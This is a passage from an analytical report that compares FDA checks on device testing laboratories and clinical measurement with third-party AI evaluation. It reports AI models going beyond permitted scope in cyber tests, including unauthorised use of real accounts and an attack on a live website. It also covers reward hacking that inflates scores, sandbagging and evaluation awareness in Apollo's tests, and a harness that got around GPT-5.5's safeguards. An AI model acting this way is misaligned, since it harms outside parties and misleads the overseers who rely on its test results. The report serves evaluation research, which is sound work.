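Six days later, FDA inspectors arrived at Mid-Link, a testing company in Tianjin, China. They found studies in which several animals had each gained exactly 0.5 gram between weighings. Mid-Link's president and one of its study directors agreed that this was impossible. According to FDA's *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024), the study director explained that when technicians couldn't get a steady reading from the scale, they took the previous day's weight and added a bit. In another study, the staff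 numbered the animals 1 to 5 in every cage but didn't record the cage, so nobody could tell which animals had received the test material.

After Mid-Link, the inspectors went to a laboratory in Suzhou that belongs to Soochow University's Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute and trades as SDWH. FDA sent SDWH a warning letter, *Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute dba SDWH* (2024), on 10 September 2024, the same day it sent a letter to Mid-Link. It also announced that it did not intend to authorize devices if the decision depended on data from either company.

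#### How FDA recognized copied results

FDA had also been comparing Mid-Link's reports with one another. It found that cell toxicity studies from different dates had identical or nearly identical results, and that guinea pig studies had identical sets of body weights for different groups of animals. It presented these findings to the company on 30 December 2024.

A rough calculation shows why matching weights are strong evidence. Suppose guinea pig weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation (σ) of 20 grams, and the laboratory records them in whole grams. The probability that two unrelated animals have the same recorded weight is then about 1/(2σ√π), or 1.4%. Two lists of ten animals match in order only if all ten pairs match, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 billion billion. Even if FDA compared 50 million pairs of reports, it would be very unlikely to find one such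 match by chance.

Mid-Link promised an investigation with independent verification. FDA (2025) replied on 26 February 2025 that the company had not fully answered any of its five requests, including why its own quality checks had missed the problem. It said it would reject all study data from Mid-Link until the company showed it had dealt with the issues. FDA took the same step against SDWH, and Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* (2025) reported both decisions on 22 May.

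A third company, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou, received a similar letter in June 2026. FDA (2026) described identical tissue findings in several studies of different device components, mice that all gained weight at every weighing, and identical handwritten records in separate studies. Staff had also used photocopied forms with the observations already filled in. The company attributed the identical tissue findings to a pathologist who had since resigned. FDA replied that the study director had also signed those records, and that the company's quality assurance unit was supposed to inspect every study.

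| Laboratory | FDA inspection | Warning letter | Rejection of all study data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Link, Tianjin | 26 February to 6 March 2024 | 10 September 2024 | Letter of 26 February 2025 |
| SDWH, Suzhou | 6 to 15 March 2024 | 10 September 2024 | Public by 22 May 2025 |
| CCIC Huatongwei, Suzhou | January 2025 | 25 June 2025 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |

FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* lists all three. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) dates the notice to 25 June 2026. The notice also tells manufacturers to check cybersecurity tests run by third parties, the part of device testing closest to an AI evaluation.

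All three laboratories were separate companies from the manufacturers that hired them, but this didn't make their staff careful or honest. FDA also had an advantage over the manufacturers because it could compare reports that different customers had submitted, while each manufacturer saw mainly its own. FDA conceded that a manufacturer may struggle to spot copying from someone else's application, but it still expects manufacturers to notice obviously impossible results.

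AI testing would benefit from a similar collection of reports, held by a body that receives them from many evaluators. The body would have to interpret matches carefully, because some models give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Identical long transcripts from two different models would be much more suspicious.

### What accreditation adds

FDA also runs a voluntary program for device testing laboratories, the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA). It is based on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body that FDA recognizes first assesses the laboratory against the standard and some extra FDA requirements. The laboratory then applies to FDA, which makes its own decision. According to FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA)*, manufacturers that use an accredited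 laboratory can submit a summary report, and FDA does not intend to ask them for more information about the testing methods.

FDA received 136 applications with ASCA reports in 2025, up from 82 in 2024, and asked for a complete test report only once, according to FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025*. Of the 102 laboratories accredited at the end of the year, 98 tested electrical and other basic safety, and only 4 tested biocompatibility, the field in which FDA had found the copied data.

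FDA audited four accredited laboratories in 2025. It withdrew accreditation from two, and the other two audits were still pending when it published the report. Four audits are too few to estimate how common such problems are, especially since FDA may have chosen laboratories it already suspected. But both laboratories that lost accreditation had passed the original assessment, so either the assessors missed problems or the laboratories' standards slipped afterwards.

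FDA's *Withdrawn ASCA Testing Laboratories* lists four withdrawals by the agency between January 2024 and January 2026. All four laboratories were in China, and two were branches of SGS, a large international testing company. FDA had concerns about data integrity at some of them but does not say which.

CCIC Huatongwei also had a certificate, though not through ASCA. IAS (2024), an accreditation body, attested that the laboratory met ISO/IEC 17025 from 29 May 2024, about seven months before FDA inspected it. Accreditation applies only to the test methods listed on the certificate. Many of these are for electrical safety and packaging, so the certificate is not clear evidence that the assessors approved the tests FDA later faulted. A customer should therefore read the list. FDA told manufacturers in its first warning that hiring an ASCA laboratory is no substitute for checking the data independently.

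### Is the AI evaluator competent?

An AI evaluator needs to know the subject and how to get a model to perform. A virologist may write good questions but give up after one refusal. A skilled programmer may get long answers from the model without noticing that they are wrong. The EU code calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". It exempts a developer from this requirement if the developer's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

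The yearly audits under Illinois's SB 315 require different skills from testing models. A good auditor of company procedures may not know how to test a model's hacking ability, so a developer or regulator shouldn't treat one qualification as proof of the other.

Laboratories often demonstrate competence through proficiency testing, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and compare results. This should work even better for AI, because any number of evaluators can test the same model, while two laboratories can't test the same animal. An organizer could train a model to have a hidden skill, give evaluators a fixed time to look for it, and publish how many succeeded. An evaluator that missed the skill would struggle to persuade anyone that its next failure to find a dangerous ability was good evidence that the model lacked it.

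### Can evaluators be independent if the developer pays?

A developer that chooses its evaluator can avoid one that found problems last time. The evaluator knows this and may soften a report without being asked. Drug trials have the same conflict of interest, because the sponsor picks and pays the investigators, and FDA's disclosure rule suggests which payments to worry about most. A fixed fee that doesn't depend on the findings is fairly harmless, but a bonus if the model launches on time is much worse, and so are shares in the developer.

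FDA's list already covers stakes in private companies, which include many AI developers. AI evaluators should also disclose free computing credits, other contracts with the same developer, and staff who are negotiating for a job there.

Even with disclosure, the developer still chooses who does the test. A regulator could instead assign evaluators from an approved pool and pay them from a fee on all large developers. Evaluators would then have less reason to please a developer to win the next contract, although someone would have to decide who belongs in the pool. The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord both leave the developer to hire its own outside reviewer.

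FDA has tried something close to this with devices. Under its Third Party Review Program, makers of certain low-to-moderate-risk devices can hire an accredited organization to do the initial review of their applications, though FDA still makes the final decision. GAO's *Medical Devices*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit agency, counted 617 such reviews in fiscal years 2018 to 2025, about 2% of the total for that type of application. FDA has to audit the reviewers periodically, but GAO found that it had set no time frame for finishing an audit or telling the reviewer the result. By 2021, FDA had withdrawn one company's accreditation over alleged fraud (McCarty, 2021, *FDA alleges fraud, pulls accreditation of third-party reviewer*).

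These reviewers are in much the same position as a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. In the device program, however, FDA decides every case itself, a safeguard the Act would lack for most releases.

Government testers don't need a developer's fees, but they can have other conflicts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Since 2025, the center's mission has included defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. A company in a dispute with the administration might reasonably wonder whether political pressure would affect the center's findings, and a foreign government might wonder the same about a favorable report on an American model. FDA also answers to a political appointee, though companies can challenge its decisions in court.

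### Can the evaluator keep the model contained?

Evaluators often handle unreleased models and tasks that would be useful to criminals, so they need good security against theft. They also have to prevent the model from doing damage during the test. Blood pressure trials don't pose comparable risks, but laboratories that work with live viruses do, and they need suitable rooms and procedures as well as good scientists.

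On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests run by outside partners. The partners had reported both incidents to OpenAI. These incidents were separate from an earlier break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The AI Security Institute ran one of the tests. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The models were supposed to attack only simulated networks. The institute identified 19 events in which models went outside the permitted scope, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. In those two events, GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services without permission and made a server in the test environment reachable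 from the public internet. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

The institute had told the models which networks they could attack and had named some systems as off limits. It had not explained what they were allowed to do with the internet connection, and it considers this a possible contributing cause.

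Irregular, a security testing company, ran the other test. It told the models that they had no internet connection, which was how the environment was meant to work, but a configuration error let them reach the internet. The name Irregular had invented for a target happened to match a real web address. A model attacked the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, then found login details and used them to operate the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account.

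These descriptions come from OpenAI, which has an interest in stressing that the tests used reduced safeguards and that no sophisticated escape occurred. Even by the company's account, two experienced evaluators lost control of where their tests took place, so an evaluator's reputation can't replace checking the setup. Such a failure can also distort the results, because internet search changes what a test measures.

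An evaluator can prevent some of this with little effort. Before starting the model, the evaluator can try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. It can also give imaginary targets web addresses that end in ".test", which nobody can register. The evaluator and developer should agree in writing what the model may access, who watches it, what will stop the test and how quickly each must tell the other about a problem. OpenAI is reviewing most of these points for its own outside tests.

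Stricter containment may make a model look less capable than it is by removing its usual tools, so the institute had a good reason to allow internet access. A connection limited to approved download sites would often be a good compromise, as long as the evaluator states the restriction in the report.

### Should AI evaluators need accreditation?

Parts of ISO/IEC 17025 would suit AI evaluators. An accredited laboratory has to show that its staff are competent, its records are complete, its equipment works and its managers guard against conflicts of interest. An assessor could check all of this at an AI evaluator, along with its containment measures, without first settling which tasks best predict a real attack.

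Accrediting the tests themselves is much harder. ASCA covers a short list of biocompatibility methods and about 97 electrical safety standards, which manufacturers already use for many types of device. AI evaluation has few agreed methods, and new models quickly make old tests obsolete. If evaluators needed accreditation for a particular set of hacking tasks, they might keep using those tasks long after the results stopped being informative. For now, it would be better to accredit how an organization works and let it change its tests freely.

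A compulsory scheme could also make evaluators scarcer. ASCA has only four biocompatibility laboratories, even though biocompatibility testing is a far older field than AI evaluation. AI developers in a hurry would have to wait for the few certified evaluators, who would be under pressure to work fast. Small nonprofits and university groups would struggle most with the paperwork.

They are also among the most likely to publish unwelcome results, and a government or industry body that dislikes those results could find a technical reason to refuse accreditation. ASCA reduces this risk because it is voluntary. Manufacturers can still submit tests from other laboratories, though FDA asks more questions about them. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers, by contrast, would need a license.

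The danger to critics is smaller if accreditation affects only some kinds of finding. When an unaccredited researcher gets a model to break into a test network, other people can repeat the attack, so it matters little who discovered it. But if an evaluator reports that a model failed 100 times to break in, readers have to trust that the evaluator was skilled and tried hard. It would make sense to require accreditation when a developer wants to use a report of failure to justify a release, but to accept evidence of danger from anyone.

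## Checking that the measurement holds outside its usual setting

A skilled nurse will still record the wrong blood pressure if the cuff is faulty or doesn't fit the patient's arm. Reviewers therefore check the measuring device separately from the person using it. When participants use the device at home, reviewers also need evidence that it works there.

### Three tests of a remote device

The main reference for wrist sensors, phone apps and similar tools is FDA's *Digital Health Technologies for Remote Data Acquisition in Clinical Investigations* (2023). FDA recommends that sponsors verify each tool, validate it and test whether participants can use it.

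To verify a device, the sponsor shows that it records a physical quantity, such as acceleration or pressure, accurately and precisely. An engineer might strap a wrist sensor to a machine that shakes it by a known amount and compare the sensor's readings with that amount.

To validate the device, the sponsor shows that its output reflects the clinical event of interest in the people who will take part. A step counter, for example, uses an algorithm to turn acceleration into steps. An algorithm that works for healthy people may miscount the steps of people with Parkinson's disease who shuffle, even though the sensor records every movement correctly. FDA suggests comparing the device's count with an observer's. It also suggests looking for ordinary activities that the device could mistake for a symptom, such as a bumpy car ride that it records as a tremor.

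A usability test shows whether participants can operate the device as the protocol directs without staff present. Some may need larger buttons or a translated screen, and others may forget to charge the device.

If the protocol allows more than one brand of device, the sponsor should confirm that the different brands give consistent readings. The sponsor should also explain any difference between readings from the same device at home and in the clinic. For an entirely new measure, FDA suggests checking whether it can detect the effect of a drug already known to work.

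### What can go wrong when a test moves home

Spirometry, in which a person blows into a tube as hard as possible, is FDA's example of a test that may vary more at home. In its 2024 guidance, FDA suggests that training or supervision by video may reduce the variation.

Letting participants choose where to do a test can also bias the result, because sicker people may prefer to stay at home. Suppose blood pressure readings run five points lower at home, where people are more relaxed. If treated patients choose home visits more often than untreated ones, the drug will look better than it is. FDA wants the protocol to specify which visits take place at the site, which are remote, and which the participant can choose.

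A third problem affects trials that compare a new drug with an older one. Suppose an older drug adds 30 minutes of sleep a night compared with a placebo when measured in sleep laboratories. A sponsor might call a new drug "non-inferior" if the trial shows that it is at most 15 minutes worse than the older drug, and so keeps at least half the benefit. But if home sensors detect only a 10-minute benefit from the older drug, a new drug that does nothing would appear only 10 minutes worse and could pass. FDA advises sponsors to consult the agency before planning such a trial with remote measurements.

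### The pirfenidone trial

Roche, a Swiss drug company, funded a trial in which home spirometry spoiled the main analysis. In *Pirfenidone in patients with unclassifiable progressive fibrosing interstitial lung disease*, Maher, Corte, Fischer and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 253 patients at 70 centers to the drug pirfenidone or a placebo for 24 weeks. The patients had progressive scarring of the lungs that didn't fit any known diagnosis. The main outcome was the change in forced vital capacity, the most air a person can blow out after a full breath. Patients measured it at home once a day with a handheld spirometer.

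The researchers planned to fit a straight line through each patient's readings, use it to estimate the change over 24 weeks, and compare the average changes in the two groups. The readings varied too much within individual patients for this comparison to work, so the researchers reported medians instead. The median loss was 87.7 mL with pirfenidone and 157.1 mL with placebo. Individual results were widely spread, with the middle half of the pirfenidone group ranging from a loss of 338.1 mL to a gain of 148.6 mL.

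Staff at the trial sites also measured the patients, as a secondary outcome, and got a much clearer result. On average, patients on pirfenidone lost 95.3 mL less than those on placebo (95% confidence interval 35.9 to 154.6 mL, p = 0.002).

#### Why the home readings failed

*A review of the challenges, learnings and future directions* (Maher, Schiffman and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the trouble to the spirometer's settings. To spare patients effort, the device was set to record only one acceptable blow a day, which disabled the quality checks that compare three blows. About 2.7% of the readings were clinically implausible (below 0.5 liters or above 6 liters). Some patients also supplied very few readings, for example six in one week and then hardly any.

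A short record does a lot of damage when the analysis extends its line to 24 weeks. Single home readings had a variance of 0.028, which corresponds to a standard deviation (σ) of about 167 mL. If the daily errors are independent, the standard error of a patient's slope is:

σ / √(Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²)

Here *t* is the day of each reading and *t̄* is the average day. For readings on six consecutive days, the sum is 17.5, so the standard error is about 40 mL per day, or 6.7 liters over 24 weeks, which is more air than most people's lungs can hold. With all 168 daily readings, the standard error over 24 weeks would be only about 45 mL. A 6.7-liter error in one patient would shift the average of the 127 people on pirfenidone by 53 mL, more than half the effect measured at the sites.

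Maher and colleagues found similar problems in two other studies of home spirometry.

| Study | Correlation between home and site readings at the start | Correlation between home and site changes over time | Extra variance at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirfenidone trial, 253 patients | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.43 to 0.49 | 56% |
| STARLINER, 178 patients | 0.7 | −0.02 | 268% |
| STARMAP, 50 patients | 0.93 | 0.09 | 135% |

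The results in the first column look reassuring because patients' lung capacities differ by liters, and even a crude device can tell a large capacity from a small one. But a single patient may lose only 100 mL of capacity in 24 weeks, and day-to-day noise in the readings easily hides a loss that small. A sponsor that compared home and clinic readings only at the first visit would have concluded that the home spirometer worked well.

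After discarding more of the implausible readings, the researchers still found no significant difference between the group averages. They did find one with a mixed-effects model, which gives less weight to patients with few readings. In that analysis, patients on pirfenidone lost 113.0 mL less, close to the result from the sites. This suggests that the home readings contained useful information and that the planned analysis was a poor choice for such uneven data. It is weaker evidence than a planned result, though, because the researchers chose the new model after seeing the site measurements, and several of them worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech.

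Without the site measurements, nobody would have known which home analysis to believe. Even in STARMAP, some patients' home readings changed suddenly, and the changes would have looked real without site readings to compare them with. A sponsor trying a new way to measure its main outcome should therefore keep using the old way for at least some participants.

### How closely insurance records reproduce trials

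Researchers can also calibrate a whole method by using it on questions that better evidence has already answered. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) did this for insurance claims, which record the diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions that insurers pay for. The project, RCT-DUPLICATE, tried to reproduce the results of 32 randomized drug trials.

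The team chose trials that seemed possible to imitate with claims data. For each one, it searched three US databases for patients who had started the drug or a comparison treatment, and matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics. Before looking at the outcomes, it registered a full protocol and decided how it would judge agreement.

| Measure of agreement with the trials | All 32 | 16 closer imitations | 16 others |
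|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Compatible conclusion about statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Claims estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The 0.93 probably overstates the agreement, because the team divided the trials into closer and looser imitations after the fact. A later review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), supports the general pattern but found weaker agreement. Across 106 such comparisons, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE, the correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closer imitations.

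Many of the failures seem to have occurred because the claims analyses addressed a slightly different question from the trials. In IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the treatment cut the rate of flare-ups by 15%, but the claims analysis suggested a 13% increase. Patients had to stop their usual maintenance medicine when the trial began, which can itself cause flare-ups for a while. Patients in ordinary care didn't have to do this, so the claims analysis could have given a different result even if the claims were accurate.

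Two of the 32 trials were still running when the team made its estimates, so nobody could have adjusted the analysis to fit their results. Both estimates agreed with the eventual results on all three yes-or-no measures. Two trials is a small sample, but predictions like these are the most convincing kind of calibration.

### What moves an AI score

An AI evaluator can adapt FDA's three tests. To verify the test equipment, the evaluator can submit a known correct solution, which should earn full marks, and an empty answer, which should earn none. To validate the tasks, the evaluator must show that success on them reflects an ability to cause the harm in question. A usability test checks whether the model, as the user, can work the harness's tools. A model that can't read their output may fail an intrusion task for reasons unrelated to its hacking ability.

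#### Harness and token budget

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.5 model did better on simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which keeps the important parts of earlier work as a session grows long. An evaluator who tested the model without compaction would have underestimated it.

OpenAI recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim. To compare models, evaluators should keep the setup the same, much as FDA wants the same measurement method in every arm of a trial. To find out what one model can do, they should use the strongest credible setup. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. That is a sensible minimum because anyone who wants to misuse the model may also have Codex, but evaluators shouldn't stop there. The AI Security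 Institute's experts used Codex to build a custom attack harness for GPT-5.5, which repeatedly applied the same trick to get around the safeguards.

The token budget limits how many tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) a model can process during an attempt. The AI Security Institute points out that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. Like the missing spirometry readings, the resulting failures are not a random sample. One of the institute's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

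OpenAI reports that when the AI Security Institute raised the budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. The institute's summary, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, covers seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each time the institute multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount, with no sign of leveling off. The institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, in which Irregular also took part, reached the same conclusion about the need for large budgets.

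If a score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator hasn't found the model's limit. It would be better to report the score at several budgets, along with the cost. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $200. An attacker would spend an average of $4,000 per success, which many criminals could afford, but a reader who saw only the 5% success rate might think the model was safe.

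Tasks can also be too easy to show a model's limit. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in one of its test sets, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a human 12 hours, so the set could not show how the models would do on a task that would take a human a week.

#### Scoring and reward hacking

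METR reports its results as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as success. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that the evaluator did not intend, such as copying an answer file left in the test environment. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI gives as an example, the model's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours once METR excluded the successes that reviewers identified as reward hacking.

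The gap was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR trusts its test. When a model succeeds on nearly all the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50% success only at task lengths far beyond them, so a few changed scores can move the estimate a great deal.

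Counting every shortcut as a failure can also be wrong. If a model copies an answer file, it hasn't shown that it can break into a real network, because a real network wouldn't contain one. But if it gets in through a server flaw that the evaluators hadn't noticed, it has done what an attacker would do. Evaluators should ask whether the same shortcut could exist in a real target. If they can't tell, they should report two scores, one counting the shortcut as a success and one counting it as a failure.

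#### Other errors, and their effect on a threshold

| Problem | Usual effect on the score | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The harness lacks something the model needs | Too low | Try a second harness |
| The token budget runs out | Too low, mostly on long tasks | Raise the budget until the score levels off |
| The model refuses the task | Too low | Count refusals separately |
| The task is impossible or the scoring is wrong | Usually too low | Have a human expert solve the task in the same environment |
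| The model saw the answers in training or can find them online (contamination) | Too high | Use new, private tasks |
| The model uses an unintended shortcut | Too high | Read the successful attempts |

Sandbagging can also lower a score, and a better harness won't necessarily prevent it.

These errors can matter more than the sampling error in the earlier example, where a model completed 12 of 100 intrusion tasks and the threshold was 20%. Suppose the evaluator finds that 2 of the 12 successes relied on shortcuts that no real network would offer. Among the failures, 5 were on impossible tasks and 10 others ran out of tokens. Removing the impossible tasks leaves 95. The model's score is 10 out of 95, or 11%, if none of the 10 interrupted attempts would have succeeded, and 20 out of 95, or 21%, if all of them would have. The evaluator would have to rerun those 10 tasks with a larger token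 budget to tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

A developer might argue that a new model is safe to release because it is no better at hacking than one already on the market, which is the same kind of comparison as a non-inferiority trial. If the older model's score came from a weaker harness, the developer should retest it in the harness used for the new model. METR did this when it expanded its tasks and moved to the Inspect software, and it reported the change.

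### What the measurement guides cover

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for third-party evaluators. It builds on the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It takes three principles for designing a test from that draft: results should be comparable between models, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. It refers readers to NIST for more detail on choosing benchmarks, setting up models and writing the test software, and adds advice for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation.

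The network asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, run each task several times, compare grades given by a language model with human grades, keep full logs and report the uncertainty. They should also record the model version, the company serving it and whether the model's safeguards were on.

It also warns against tuning the harness on the tasks used for the final score. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best score will overestimate the model, because that score is partly luck. The network suggests setting aside 2 to 5 tasks for early experiments, then using 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score.

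Following these percentages requires many tasks. If an evaluator with 100 tasks keeps only 25 for the final score and the model completes 3 of them, the observed rate is again 12%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 30%, which is too wide to show that the model's true completion rate is below 20%. To keep 100 tasks for the final score, the evaluator would need about 400 in total. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks for experiments and tuning matters more than their share of the total.

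The guide leaves out much of what a release decision depends on. It doesn't cover safeguard testing, studies of how much a model helps people, or how to build new tests. It doesn't address tests of AI agents specifically, although much of its advice applies to them, and it refers readers to NIST and others for questions such as harness design. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still not know whether the measurement was good enough to justify releasing a model.

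### What a calibration study would look like

The network does recommend a simple form of calibration, in which evaluators use their early experiments to check that their results broadly match the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference. This can catch a badly configured model, but five tasks are too few to catch much else. If a fault cut a model's success rate from 80% to 40%, the model would still complete at least three of five tasks about 32% of the time.

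Evaluators may also keep adjusting their setup until it matches the developer's score, and so copy the developer's mistakes. They could reduce this risk by comparing scores on public tasks, then freezing the harness before running their private tasks.

A proper study would borrow more from RCT-DUPLICATE. A developer and an outside evaluator would each test several models on the same new tasks, after registering their methods and their measures of agreement. Each would then score both sets of attempts. The results for one model might look like this:

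| Successes in 100 tasks | Developer's scoring | Evaluator's scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's harness | 21 | 18 |
| Evaluator's harness | 15 | 12 |

In this example, the developer gets 21% and the evaluator gets 12%. Changing the harness accounts for six points of the nine-point difference and changing the scoring accounts for three, so the evaluator should work on the harness first.

The study would also need a stricter definition of agreement. On its last measure, RCT-DUPLICATE counted two results as agreeing if they differed by less than 1.96 standard errors of the difference, in either direction. Here the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so the developer's and evaluator's results would count as agreeing, even though a 20% threshold would lead to opposite decisions. Comparing the results task by task is more sensitive. If the developer's run succeeded on the same 12 tasks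 as the evaluator's and on 9 more, all 9 differences would favor the same run by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

Drug researchers could treat the randomized trials as the better evidence. In an AI evaluation, neither side's score can be assumed to be better, and the two might agree only because both sides missed the same successes. But a confirmed success is evidence of what the model can do, whichever side obtained it, so the study could count how many of the other's successes each side missed. By the evaluator's scoring, the developer's harness produced 18 successes and the evaluator's produced 12. If the 18 include all 12, the evaluator missed a third of the known successes. A reader could reasonably use that figure to judge the same evaluator's next report.

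Some published work covers parts of this design. METR compared two of its own setups when it moved to Inspect. OpenAI reports that switching to the Claude Code harness changed both scores and costs on CORE-Bench, a public test for AI agents. The institute and Irregular reached the same conclusion about token budgets. None of this work measures how often a developer and an outside evaluator would reach the same decision about the same models.

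Models and harnesses change quickly, so the parties would have to repeat a calibration study periodically. They could start with models already on the market, because no release would depend on the outcome and neither side would have much reason to distort its results.

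## Checking whether the model behaved differently under test

An accurate blood pressure cuff can still give a misleading reading if the patient's blood pressure rises when the doctor walks in. When people react to being studied, medical researchers mainly either hide information from them or measure them somewhere else. AI evaluators are trying both methods, but a model may also work out what the test is for.

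### Blinding and the white-coat effect

In a blinded trial, participants aren't told whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. If they knew, treated patients might expect to feel better and report that they did. But if the drug causes a side effect such as a dry mouth, participants may guess that they are taking it, and their expectations can then affect the results.

Blinding doesn't help with white-coat hypertension, in which a person has high readings in the clinic and normal ones elsewhere. To measure the reaction behind it, Mancia and colleagues recorded the pressure inside an artery in 48 people while a doctor came to the bedside (*Effects of blood-pressure measurement by the doctor on patient's blood pressure and heart rate*, 1983). Systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, rose by an average of 26.7 points at its peak, and diastolic pressure by 14.9. A reaction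 of that size could easily mask the effect of a drug that lowers blood pressure by five points.

The usual remedy is an ambulatory monitor, a cuff that the patient wears for about 24 hours while it takes readings automatically. This assumes that the doctor, not the cuff, causes the rise in blood pressure. Patients know they are wearing the monitor, but they have little control over the readings.

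Some patients have the reverse condition, masked hypertension, with normal readings in the clinic and high ones elsewhere. This pattern is more worrying for an AI evaluator, because a model that behaves well in a test and badly after release would pass.

Someone claiming compensation for memory loss may exaggerate it, so neuropsychologists use symptom validity tests. A person with no memory of the answers should get about half of a set of two-choice questions right by guessing. Guessing would produce 35 or fewer correct answers out of 100 only about 0.2% of the time, so a person with that score probably knew many of the answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this kind of test on AI models.

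The test didn't work well on language models. When researchers instructed small models to underperform, the models tended to favor one answer position instead of avoiding the correct answer. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), describes the same pattern in Meta's small Llama-3-8B model. A score near chance therefore doesn't show whether a model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

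### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or apparent recognition, that it is being tested. A model can recognize a test and still perform as well as it is able to, so evaluators need to check separately for deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Some evidence also links awareness to sandbagging. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when researchers increased their awareness.

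To measure sandbagging, an evaluator has to know what the model could have scored. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses harmless questions, keeping only those the model answers correctly when asked plainly. The researchers then ask them again with a note presenting them as part of an invented test for dangerous capabilities. They also train the model on made-up documents that make the note believable. If the model now gets the same questions wrong, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation.

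This wouldn't work as well with the 100 intrusion tasks from the earlier example. A model might treat any request to break into a network as a dangerous-capability test and underperform with or without a note.

### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

Apollo Research gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on a test. The model learned from the context that a high score might lead its developer to block its deployment or remove some of its abilities. According to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of questions correctly on the main test despite an incentive to score below 50%, and 100% on two simpler question sets.

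Apollo also read the model's reasoning, the working text it writes before answering. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) in 52% of the samples with the incentive and 0% of the comparison samples without it. The phrase "sandbagging/deception eval" appeared in some of the reasoning from the samples with the incentive.

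GPT-5.5's reasoning offers a clue about why it got this score. The model may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it recognized a test of honesty. In the second case, it could act differently when a similar incentive arises in real use. The 0% suggests that the incentive revealed the test, much as patients can infer from a dry mouth that they are on the real drug.

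The high score is still decent evidence. Even if all the wrong answers came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model's accuracy on those samples was about 99%, assuming each sample counts equally. The test can also detect sandbagging, since GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that didn't sandbag on any task of this kind. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 sandbagging to avoid losing capabilities. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether GPT-5.5 was aware of being tested without saying so.

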